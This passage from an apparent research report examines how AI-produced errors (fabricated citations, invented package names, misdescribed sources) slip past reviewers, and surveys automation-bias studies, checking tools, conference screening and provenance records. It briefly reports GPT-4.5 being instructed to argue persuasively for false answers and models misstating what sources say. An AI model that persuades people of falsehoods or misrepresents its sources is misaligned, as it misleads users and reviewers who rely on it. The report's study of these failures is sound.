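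Zhao and colleagues found that most citations of nonexistent papers get past both arXiv's moderators and journals, even though they are the easiest errors in the table to find. They seem at first to contradict this account, because they would be the first errors to disappear if only the effort of a single check mattered.

The other two factors explain much of this. In a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% of 30 reviewers said they don't thoroughly check references, and 80% had never suspected a fake one in a submission. Of 94 authors, 41.5% paste in ready-made reference entries without checking them, and 13 of 75 cite AI-suggested papers without reading them. A fake reference also causes no visible trouble, because the paper reads the same with or without it. Checking takes longer than it seems, too. At a minute each, 50 references take a reviewer most of an hour, usually to find one fake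 or none.

The survey is small and relies on self-reports. But when the journal editor Alison Johnston made checking references part of her job, she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions. In the survey, 44.4% also said they would check a suspicious reference privately or ignore it, so the author and editor may never hear about it.

### A correction that removed only the quotation marks

Assigning someone to check for errors isn't always enough. In January 2026, lawyers in a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees filed a brief in Delaware's Court of Chancery with fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The judge's July order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) describes what happened next.

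The other side pointed out the errors five days after the filing. The next day, the lawyer responsible admitted he had used generative AI to revise the text, blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review and filed a corrected brief. The false statements were no longer in quotation marks, but the brief still described the cases inaccurately. When the other side objected again, he insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments.

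One of those authorities was *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*. The corrected brief cited it for the idea that people who run an organization almost always have a personal financial stake aligned with it. That idea does not appear in the decision, which is about using company funds for personal benefit.

The lawyer made the error harder to find by removing the quotation marks. Anyone can disprove a quotation by searching the decision for the exact words, but to disprove a paraphrase they have to read the decision and judge whether the paraphrase is a reasonable reading of it. The change moved the error from the second row of the table to the third.

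Other lawyers have also confirmed that a case exists without checking what it says. The news site Spill reproduces a court order criticizing an article in which a lawyer wrote, "I checked the cases but not the quotes." The court replied that nobody has checked a case until they have verified that it contains the quotation or supports the point.

According to Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the lawyer who signed the Delaware brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He assigned the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. In November the court ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm. Each person involved may have relied on the others, which is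 why Will stressed that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to verify.

She had already ruled for his clients on the underlying dispute in February, by which time she knew about the errors. The false account of the law remained after a correction, but there is no sign that it got into a ruling.

### How often real sources fail to support the claim

Unsupported citations were common long before chatbots. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 citations made between 1984 and 2022. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way, including 8.0% that seriously misrepresented the source. Some of the other errors were citations of a review or other secondary source instead of the original research, which many of the studies counted as wrong. The error rate did not improve over the period. Results varied so much between studies that the rate in a new one could plausibly be anywhere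 from 5% to 46%, so the average is only a rough guide to any particular field.

These figures give a human baseline for judging AI systems. *MagTrace* (2026) had language models report the magnetic order of materials, the pattern in which their atomic magnets line up, and cite papers as evidence. The cited paper's abstract contradicted the model's claim in 21 of 122 cases (17%) without a search tool, 65 of 1,274 (5%) with a single search, and 36 of 550 (7%) with an agent that could search repeatedly. Searching also reduced citations of nonexistent papers.

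In biomedicine, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real works that three models gave when answering unsolved research questions. Of these, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% did not support it. A second model acting as judge put the unsupported share at 10.6%. One model, DeepSeek-V4, supplied 72% of the citations, so the totals mostly reflect its work. The audit detected no link between a wrong citation and whether the rest of the answer was well grounded, so reviewers can't infer from a good answer that its citations are sound.

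A model can also misdescribe a paper it has been given. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested six systems on whether they could tell if a research question had already been studied. When given relevant papers, the systems described papers as near matches 38 times, and independent checks rejected 26 of those descriptions. When the systems checked their own descriptions, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept nine of the 12 right ones, so they had the information they needed to correct most of the errors. In a larger set of wrong near-match claims, between 58% and 90%, depending on the system, came with an acknowledgment that the question was still open, so a reviewer who checked only that conclusion would have found nothing wrong.

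The range of 17% to 33% mentioned earlier for legal research tools comes from Magesh and Surani's *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), which a journal published in 2025. They tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and counted an answer as hallucinated if it stated something false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The tools did better than GPT-4 on its own, but LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. The systems tested date from 2024 or earlier.

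AI systems with search had error rates of 5% to 16%, close to the human baseline of 8%, so these results don't show that they cite less accurately than people. But the studies differ in subject and method, and an abstract that contradicts a claim is a narrower failure than a paper that doesn't support it. AI is clearly faster, since a model can produce hundreds of citations in the time a person takes to read one paper.

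The rates also depend heavily on who or what does the checking. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes an automatic checker with a threshold set to catch 90% of easy mismatches between claims and passages. At the same threshold, it caught only 37% of the harder unsupported claims that people had labelled. If the checker reads only the beginning of a cited passage, it makes the opposite mistake of missing support further down, and the apparent error rate rises severalfold.

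Human reviewers face the same obstacles when checking references. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a program that checks references. The program could get a free full text for only 57.6% of them. It found the relevant passage 98% of the time when searching an abstract and 68% when searching a whole paper. A peer reviewer without library access could be unable to open about four in ten of the sources, and would have to search through many of the others.

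### Experiments on people who review AI output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

In summer 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half of them, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the gap came entirely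 from the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points in those cases.

NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the advice, so the effect must have been larger still among the doctors who read it. However, the comparison group had correct advice rather than none, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from bad recommendations with the benefit from good ones.

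Doctors also missed errors when their whole task was to edit a draft. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with them, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. This implies that errors survived review 65% to 75% of the time, though the figure is imprecise because there were so few doctors and drafts.

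An older experiment on mammograms fits less well with the idea that the effort of checking explains which errors reviewers miss. The evidence was on the screen, and reading it was the reviewers' job. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

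Experience helped, which suggests that the effort of checking should be measured by difficulty as well as time. A beginner can look at an image in seconds but may not be able to form a confident opinion about it without help. The test was also harsh, since the suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites similar research, which found that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify. Research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations can increase misplaced trust, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

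Wrong advice can be worse than no advice. In a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI support made a right decision ten times as likely, but incorrect support lowered accuracy below the level reached without AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 863 people in which access to AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by 17 percentage points. Raising the stakes reduced the loss to 11 points, so people can be more careful when the outcome matters to them.

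AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" responses by about 30 percentage points, and the drop did not differ significantly between high and low stakes.

Reviewers sometimes do well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who was in the room can compare the note with their memory of what the patient said. Even then, omissions are harder to catch, because the doctor has to notice that something is missing. Checking also takes time. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, so a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. The trial in Pakistan allowed more than 12 minutes per case and didn't vary the time, so it can't show how much worse hurried doctors would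 do.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports an encouraging result from real clinics. It tested whether doctors who received a chatbot's material on their patients copied it into their notes. A program trained to tell their notes from those of other doctors did hardly better than chance. The paper calls this compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. That seems right as far as wholesale copying goes, but the test could easily miss an occasional wrong detail copied into a note, and it doesn't show whether the doctors noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

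### Who looks at code from agents

Programmers have a formal review step, but the reviewer isn't always independent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the developer who invoked the agent was the only reviewer for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests on GitHub. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes were also merged several times faster and received less discussion per line. A developer who asked for a feature can see whether it works, but may not notice a requirement they forgot to mention.

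In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. But Agarwal and colleagues also cite research in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. And the comparison with human-written changes can reverse, depending on whether the developer who ran the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author.

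A review record shows that somebody looked at a change but reveals little about what they looked for. In the security-related pull requests described earlier, a new security warning made little difference to whether maintainers accepted a change.

### When a missed error compounds

An error a reviewer misses is most likely to spread when many people reuse the work, trust the source, have no independent way to learn the right answer, and discover problems late.

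*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these conditions in a series of experiments. In the first, 123 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. For each student, GPT-4.5 was either always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations, and the student saw the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer.

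The assistant was more persuasive when it had a good record. After four correct answers, it persuaded 95% of the students, and 96% when its fifth answer was false. After four wrong answers, it persuaded 61%. These rates are high partly because the last question was one the student had felt unsure about. The students were also no more accurate on that question after the conversations, with 51% right before and 47% after.

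The students learned to distrust a bad assistant only if they saw the right answers. Over the whole series, Jones and colleagues report that people who got this feedback followed a reliable assistant 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. The instructions had warned everyone that the assistant might be wrong and told them to think critically, but this evidently did not make up for the lack of feedback.

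An ordinary assistant isn't told to defend false answers, so these rates don't carry over directly to everyday use. But people often ask an assistant about things they don't know, and they may not find out whether the answer was right for months, if ever. In that respect, the experiments without feedback are closer to real work.

In the simple model of reuse, trust in the source and the lack of an independent answer lower d, the chance of detection. Late feedback allows more rounds of reuse before anyone starts correcting. If nobody checks and each error leaves two copies, three rounds produce 14 copies (2 + 4 + 8) and ten rounds produce 2,046.

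Wide reuse can expose an error that causes a visible failure. If thousands of people run a program that crashes on an undefined name, one of them will probably report it soon. But an unsupported citation can go unreported even with thousands of readers, because nothing visibly fails when they read it.

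## Checks that stop an error before it is reused

A fake reference or an invented package name is easiest to remove while it is still in a single draft. Some tools can keep such errors out of the draft. Automatic lookup finds many of the rest, but it also raises false alarms that someone has to review. Rules can make authors responsible for checking, but they work only if people follow them or expect to be caught breaking them.

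### Tools that can't produce an invented name

A model that writes out a whole reference can get any part of it wrong. Some academic search tools therefore have the model cite a code and leave the rest to an ordinary program. Tay describes one way to do this:

1. A database gives every passage it holds a unique identifier. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves the relevant passages along with their identifiers.
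2. The model writes an answer and cites only the identifiers. If the question is about Singapore's oldest public branch library, it might answer "Queenstown" and add the identifier of the passage it used.
3. A program checks that each identifier belongs to a passage the system retrieved. If one doesn't, the model has to try again.
4. The program replaces each identifier with the full reference from the database.

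The model can still make up an identifier, but the program will catch it, because comparing two codes requires no judgment. Users therefore see only references to works in the database, though these can still contain the database's own mistakes. In the test of 100 references mentioned earlier, Tay's automatic checker matched 93 to a real work, 14 of them with small errors such as a wrong year. It flagged the other seven as suspicious, but those were real works too.

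General chatbots usually write the reference themselves, even when they can search the web. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with web search for the reference details of 931 papers. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. A program then used identifiers such as DOIs to fetch the official records, and the models revised their entries to match. This raised the share of fully correct entries to 78.3%, and the models rarely made a correct detail wrong.

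The true improvement may be smaller, because the same program supplied many of the records that Rao and Callison-Burch used as the right answers, though they checked these against other databases. The remaining errors also show the weakness of letting a model do the revising. In Tay's four steps, the program fills in the details and the model cannot change them.

Package names suit this approach because a registry has a complete list of them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, describe a program that applies such a list while the model is writing. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. PackMonitor does nothing until the model writes "pip install", the command for installing a Python package. From then on, it

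1. adds each possible next token to the part of the name the model has already written;
2. sets the token's probability to zero if no name on the list begins that way;
3. lets the name end only when it matches a whole name on the list.

The list contained 706,618 names from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. PackMonitor reduced the share of nonexistent packages in five models' recommendations from between 3% and 8% to zero. It added between 0.06 and 0.58 seconds to the average answer and did not change the models' scores on a standard programming test.

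Other remedies did less well. Putting real package names in the prompt lowered one model's rate of invented packages from 8.4% to 5.8% but slightly raised another's. Retraining a model on examples without invented packages cut its rate from 16.1% to 2.7% on a different set of tasks, but its score on the programming test fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

The zero follows from PackMonitor's design, so the experiment mainly shows that the program works as intended and adds little overhead. The five models tested were also small and dated from 2023 and 2024. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) found that newer models almost never invent packages on ordinary programming tasks. PackMonitor's developers tested it only on installation commands in chat answers, so it is unclear how well it would work on files that list a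 project's packages or with agents that carry out whole tasks.

The guarantee also depends on which packages are on the list. Because Eriksen registered react-codeshift, the invented package described earlier, a filter using an up-to-date list from npm would let a model recommend it. Hillah and colleagues tried to catch such cases by also checking a package's age, number of releases and author information. This produced ten extra warnings, all about two packages that a simple lookup had accepted. The researchers did not establish that either package was malicious, and their program estimated only about a 30% probability that something was wrong. A warning at that level justifies looking more closely at the package but not blocking it.

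In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis argues for changing how authors produce documents so that AI can't easily add false citations, because checking finished text is difficult and error-prone. That seems right as a long-term aim. For now, journals and conferences receive reference lists from authors who use different tools, so they also need a way to check the finished text.

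### Looking up a finished reference list

RefChecker is a free program for this. Russinovich, in *RefChecker*, describes three stages:

1. The program searches five academic databases for each reference. It marks a reference as suspicious if none of them has it, if its DOI or link leads to a different paper, or if fewer than 60% of the authors match. The last test applies only to references with at least three authors. Small differences, such as a year that is off by one, don't count.
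2. A language model searches the web for the suspicious references. It has to find a page for the work itself, so a mention in another paper's reference list is not enough.
3. If the model finds such a page, the program compares its title, authors and year with the reference. The reference remains an error if they differ substantially.

The requirement in the second stage guards against the kind of false corroboration that misled ChatGPT about the Williamson phantom.

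In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran RefChecker on accepted papers from the AI conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and from USENIX Security, a computer security conference. They counted a reference only if the cited work did not exist or the author list was substantially wrong. In 2025 about one in 20 NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers had at least two likely hallucinated references, and some award-winning papers had them too. One scan of a whole conference cost about $0.04 a paper. At that price, checking all 19,525 valid submissions to ICLR 2026 would cost about $780, so the price of running the program is hardly an obstacle.

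However, "likely" is the program's own classification, and even a low rate of false alarms could produce a figure like one in 20. If every paper had 50 references, all real, and each reference had an independent 0.7% chance of a false alarm, about one paper in 20 would have two or more.

Russinovich and colleagues also found that the numbers rose at several conferences after ChatGPT came out. False alarms alone don't easily explain the rise, since they should affect older papers too. The evidence for an increase is therefore better than the evidence for the exact figure.

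### Why most flags can be wrong

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five citation-checking programs on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, mismatched authors and works they could not verify.

| Program | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
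|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but it flagged half of the good references. Some mistakes arose because the programs misread references in PDF files or the databases were incomplete. The test is small and includes problems other than invented works, so RefChecker's narrower verdict of "likely hallucinated" may be much more reliable than these figures suggest.

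In another way the test was easy on the programs, because nearly a third of its references had problems. Ordinary papers have far fewer, and the rarer the fakes are, the larger the share of flags that will be false. If b is the share of references that are fake, d the chance that the program flags a fake one and a the chance that it flags a real one, the share of flags that are right is

b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·a)

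Suppose that 0.3% of references are fake, and that a program flags 95% of the fake ones and 1% of the real ones. Out of 100,000 references, 300 are fake and the program flags 285 of them. It also flags 997 of the 99,700 real ones. Only 285 of the 1,282 flagged references, or about 22%, are fake.

A program that caught every fake would raise the share of correct flags only to 23%. Reducing false alarms helps far more. If the program flagged 0.1% of real references instead of 1%, 74% of its flags would be right. At the 1% rate, an author with 50 real references also has about a 40% chance of getting at least one false flag.

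False alarms have already produced an incorrect research finding. In the first version of a paper on 50 surveys of research on language models, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations could not be resolved, and treated this as evidence of widespread hallucination. İlter then audited the same surveys again in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) and found that none of the 939 citations the first version had called phantoms was fabricated.

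The checking software had caused most of the trouble. It read the references from PDF files and often included some of the text after a DOI, which made valid DOIs fail. It also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 surveys. For the second audit, İlter used the papers' source files, never treated a failed search as proof that a work did not exist, and examined the unresolved cases by hand. İlter found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14%.

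None of the 939 supposed phantoms flagged by the first audit was fabricated, so it must have missed all 13 real fakes. Nine of the 13 were in surveys from which the software had extracted nothing. Nine of the 13 were hybrids that combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and a changed title or venue, and two of these hybrids had the real work's correct arXiv number. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine hybrids.

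Other careful audits have also found far fewer fake references than they first flagged. Denny and colleagues found that most suspicious references in computing education papers were real works with wrong or variant details. After checking by hand, they identified 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026.

### Screening at conferences

According to Naddaf and Quill, the company GPTZero used such a program to screen more than 700,000 citations in submissions to the 2026 ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. It flagged 9,000 citations, about 1.3%, for people to check, and around 1,000 manuscripts contained at least one of them. That rate is close to the one in the made-up example above, but it doesn't show how many of the flags were right.

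ICLR's organizers acknowledge that the system had a "significant false positive rate" (ICLR, 2026). For instance, it would flag a real paper if the authors had translated its title into English. The organizers therefore had the area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, look at the flagged references first. The program chairs then checked them all again by hand, so at least three people looked at each affected paper. They rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference, without completing the normal review, and gave authors a way to appeal.

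The organizers declined to tell Naddaf and Quill how many papers they rejected for this reason. The number was at most 779, the total that ICLR rejected for violations of all kinds. So at least about a fifth of the roughly 1,000 flagged manuscripts either passed the check or left the process another way, such as by withdrawal.

This is the right way to treat a flag, but it takes a lot of work. If a person needs two minutes to check a citation, checking 9,000 of them once takes 300 hours. The program still saves a great deal of labor, because checking all 700,000 at the same speed would take more than 23,000 hours.

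Screening can also catch fake references that reviewers have missed. At the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), reviewers found many nonexistent references, and the organizers rejected those submissions. A final check of the accepted papers then found over 100 more with such references. According to ACL, senior organizers reviewed every automatic flag by hand and then rejected these papers too, in time to keep them out of the published proceedings.

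### AI models as checkers

Looking up a title is a narrow task, but finding a security flaw in a program or a mistake in an argument requires understanding the work. A language model can read far more of that work than a person can.

Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, tested AI code review on 26 programming tasks that invite security flaws, such as putting a user's input into a database query. A Claude model wrote each program, a Claude model acting as reviewer looked for flaws, and the writer then revised the code. Two ordinary scanning programs counted the likely flaws before and after. Across the four models tested as writers, the average number of likely flaws per program fell by 42%, from 1.34 to 0.78.

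When the writer also received the scanners' warnings, the drop was 57%. That comparison is a little unfair, because the same scanners were used to measure the result. The 42% drop is better evidence that the AI reviewer helped, because the writer had not seen the warnings.

Depending on the model and the setup, between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced a type of flaw that the scanners had not found in the original program. The check is therefore worth running again after a repair, even if the original problem has gone.

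A common objection to AI reviewers is that similar models may miss the same errors. Let m be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular error. It is higher for some errors than for others. If two reviewers have the same m for each error but otherwise work independently, the share of errors that both miss is

average of m² = (average of m)² + variance of m

Suppose two reviewers work independently and each misses 20% of errors on average. If all errors are equally hard to spot, only 4% will get past both. But if a quarter of the errors escape each reviewer 80% of the time, and the rest are always caught, 16% will get past both. The second reviewer then catches only another 4% of the errors, although each reviewer still misses 20% when tested alone.

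How often real models miss the same errors probably depends on the task. Hanqing Zhao pointed out that the same bugs turn up in separate projects whose developers use the same models, which suggests that a second copy of a model could easily overlook the first copy's mistakes. A scanner or a database is a better check on a model because it works differently. RefChecker makes some use of this by comparing the page its model finds with the reference, so the model's approval alone can't clear a suspicious entry.

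### Rules that make someone responsible

Courts, conferences and journals generally hold people responsible for what they submit, whatever tools they used. The Delaware judge in the case described earlier stressed that a lawyer can't delegate the duty to verify. ICLR requires authors to disclose their use of language models, holds them responsible for the output and treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics.

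ArXiv's one-year ban applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that authors did not check what a model produced, according to Tay. Hallucinated references count as such evidence, and so do stray remarks from the chatbot or dummy figures that the authors forgot to fill in. Once the year is over, arXiv will take the authors' papers only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced these rules in posts on X rather than on a formal policy page, so some authors may not know about them.

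The high standard of proof makes sense because automatic checks are often wrong. It would be unjust to ban someone for a year because a program could not find an obscure book.

Journals tend to be more flexible. Most publishers require authors to disclose AI use, though they differ on which uses count. Wiley told Naddaf and Quill that it may simply ask authors to clarify minor problems. All five publishers in *Nature*'s analysis said they check references during screening and editing, but each had more than five publications in the sample with references the journalists could not verify.

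A rule alone doesn't stop every error. NeurIPS treated hallucinated citations as grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance, but GPTZero reported 100 of them in 53 papers accepted by the 2025 conference. GPTZero sells checking software, so it benefits from publicity about such cases. The rule may still have prevented some fake citations.

Some authors probably don't realize they are taking a risk. NeurIPS suggested to Fortune (2026) that authors may have given a model a partial description of a paper and asked it for a formatted reference. Someone who does this may have a real paper in mind and assume the model is only formatting the reference. The threat of punishment won't change their behavior unless they also learn that models get reference details wrong.

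Whether checking a reference is worth an author's time also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose again that one reference in 200 is fake, but that a ban would be as bad for the author as losing 100 hours of work, and that an author who leaves in a fake has a 5% chance of a ban. Checking a reference then saves the author the equivalent of 90 seconds of work on average, about as long as a search might take. If the chance of a ban is only 0.5%, the saving falls to nine seconds. A severe penalty may therefore have little effect unless somebody also screens the papers.

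The evidence that these measures reduce errors varies a lot in strength. PackMonitor and the program that fetches official reference records both reduced errors in direct comparisons. Screening at ICLR and the computational linguistics conference removed papers with confirmed fakes, but neither case shows how many fakes remained. NeurIPS and the five publishers provide much weaker evidence either way, because we don't know what would have happened there without a rule. A better test of arXiv's ban would compare the change in its rate of fake references after the announcement with the change on a similar site without a ban, since better models could lower the rate on both.

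### A real source can still be the wrong one

The lookups described here cannot show that a source supports the claim it is cited for. In Tay's four-step design, the model might take a fact from one retrieved paper and attach the identifier of another. A program can catch some of these mix-ups with an extra check. A model that cites the right paper but exaggerates its findings is harder to catch, because the reference itself is correct.

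PackMonitor has the same limit. It can guarantee that a package is on the list, but the package may do a different job or fail to work with the rest of the program. Because the filter only requires the finished name to be on the list, it could steer a model from an invented name to a real package that nobody wanted.

Some newer tools try to check whether a cited source supports the claim. Tay mentions SemanticCite, which compares a claim with the full text of the cited paper and classes it as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. Tay warns that no such method is foolproof. Journals that use automatic checks would therefore do well to label the result "this work exists" instead of "verified", so that reviewers know they still have to read the source.

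## Provenance records and corrections that reach the copies

Some errors get past every check and come to light only after people have built on them. Somebody then has to find the artifacts that contain the error. This is much easier with provenance, a record of where content came from, what went into it and who or what changed it.

A complete provenance record might show which model wrote a sentence, which source it used and which editor approved it, but the sentence could still be false. Verifying the sentence means checking it against something independent of the system that produced it. If the source turns out to be wrong, though, the record shows what else relied on it and needs rechecking.

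### Tracing an error through its copies

A derivation graph is a map of what came from what. Each artifact is a point, and an arrow runs from one artifact to another if somebody used the first to make the second. With such a graph, a recall works much like a recall of contaminated food:

1. Mark the faulty item, with the date and a description of the fault.
2. Follow every arrow that leads away from it, then every arrow from the artifacts at the other end, until there are none left.
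3. Recheck each artifact found this way. Correct or withdraw those that relied on the error and clear the rest.
4. Tell the people who use the artifacts that failed.

Jarmak describes a similar procedure for the memory an agent keeps between sessions. When a user has a record deleted, the system must also find the summaries, profiles and search indexes made from it, stop using them and rebuild them from the remaining records. A system can pass tests of its ordinary tasks while a deleted fact still influences its answers, so Jarmak recommends testing deletion separately.

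The recheck in step 3 is important because a link doesn't prove that an error passed along it. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) followed 10.5 million biomedical papers. Journals later retracted 0.27% of the papers that cited one retracted paper, compared with 0.035% of those that cited none. Far fewer papers are retracted than contain errors, but these figures suggest that a link is a good reason to check a paper, though not enough to justify withdrawing it.

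Missing links are a bigger problem than surplus ones. Suppose each link in a chain has a chance r of being on record, independently of the others. A recall then reaches a copy n steps away with probability

r^n

If r is 90%, the recall finds only 59% of the copies that are five steps away.

The invented package name react-codeshift, which spread to 237 repositories, shows what existing records would reveal. GitHub records where each fork came from, so a recall could go straight from the original repository to its forks. Pasting a file into another project creates no such link. This table assumes that the last three copies are outside the forks:

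| Copy | Fork records | Search for an identical file | Search for the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork with the file unchanged | Found | Found | Found |
| File pasted into another project | Missed | Found | Found |
| Japanese translation | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Command changed from npx to bunx | Missed | Missed | Found |

Eriksen advises developers to search their code for "npx react-codeshift", but that would miss commands that use bunx, so searching for "react-codeshift" alone is safer. Text search works well here because the name is rare and has to stay the same for the command to run. Someone trying to find and correct copies of a wrong dose or date would have nothing so distinctive to search for, and would depend much more on recorded links.

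The original file seems to have been fixed within five months. The security company Snyk audited the skill in March 2026, and its report, *react-modernization* (2026), describes the skill as running jscodeshift and codemod, without mentioning the invented package. But a fork keeps its old files until its owner merges the new version, and a pasted file isn't linked to the original, so it doesn't receive updates.

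### What the available records contain

Several kinds of provenance record are already in use:

| Record | What it contains | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI co-author marks | Which AI tool contributed to a commit | Work by tools or people that add no mark |
| Signed build records, such as in-toto | Who carried out each step in building a program, and on which files | Faults in the code that went into the build |
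| Software bills of materials | The packages and versions inside a program | Code that somebody pasted in |
| Dataset documentation | Where the data came from and how people collected and cleaned it | The history of any single item |
| Content credentials | A signed history of how someone made and edited an image or video | Screenshots and copies without the history |
| Labels passed between agents | The source of a statement and whether it is still current | Statements that an agent summarizes without the label |

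A signed build record can be accurate even if the program is faulty. Hillah and colleagues note that in-toto covers the build, which comes after a model has chosen a package name. If the model chose the wrong package, the signature would only confirm that the build used that package.

Co-author marks miss many AI contributions even when nobody is hiding the use of AI. In the mathematics project behind *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem* (2026), language models wrote all the code, but only 28.4% of the 2,778 commits carry an AI mark. In the early months, the agents ran on the developers' computers and saved their work under the developers' names. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) found no agent co-author marks in 181,555 commits from a university course, although some students credited AI tools in their written descriptions.

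Asking contributors to disclose their use of AI doesn't guarantee that they will. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes one project that makes contributors choose between "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" and "mostly human-written", but notes that it is unclear whether people follow such rules. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) looked at eight scientific Python projects that all ask for disclosure. In the median project, 4.56% of pull requests from 2026 contained a disclosure. The median was 0.43% in 11 quantum computing projects, only three of which ask for disclosure. Actual use of AI is probably much higher in both groups.

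Some projects don't want the marks. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined the instruction files that popular repositories give to agents. Among those with rules on commit messages, about 7.5% forbid crediting AI and 3.5% require it. For pull requests, 5.8% require disclosure and 1.9% forbid it. Contributors may therefore have to leave out a mark in one place and disclose their use of AI in another.

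Marks are also easy to remove. *Agent or Human?* (2026) notes that developers can switch them off or delete them, and reports that 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human in one dataset contained explicit signs of an agent. People who expect reviewers to treat AI work more harshly have a reason to remove marks, but there is little evidence that reviewers do so. In the security-related pull requests described earlier, maintainers rarely gave distrust of AI as a reason for rejection, though many gave no reason.

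Provenance records also have drawbacks. Jarmak cites research in which labelling AI-generated code increased reviewers' mental effort, and warns that reviewers may stop noticing the label if nearly every change has one. Complete logs of an agent's work can contain passwords and personal information, so keeping them creates a security risk.

The most serious objection is that an incomplete record can give reviewers false confidence. If they get used to seeing AI marks, they may assume that an unmarked commit is human work and look at it less closely. Jarmak recommends testing whether marks survive routine operations such as copying a patch or combining several commits into one.

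An "AI-generated" label isn't much help in a recall because it doesn't identify the source of the error. A note recording the repository and version a file was copied from is far more useful, and it doesn't require anyone to admit to using AI. Software could add such notes automatically when people copy files, which would probably work better than relying on people to disclose AI use.

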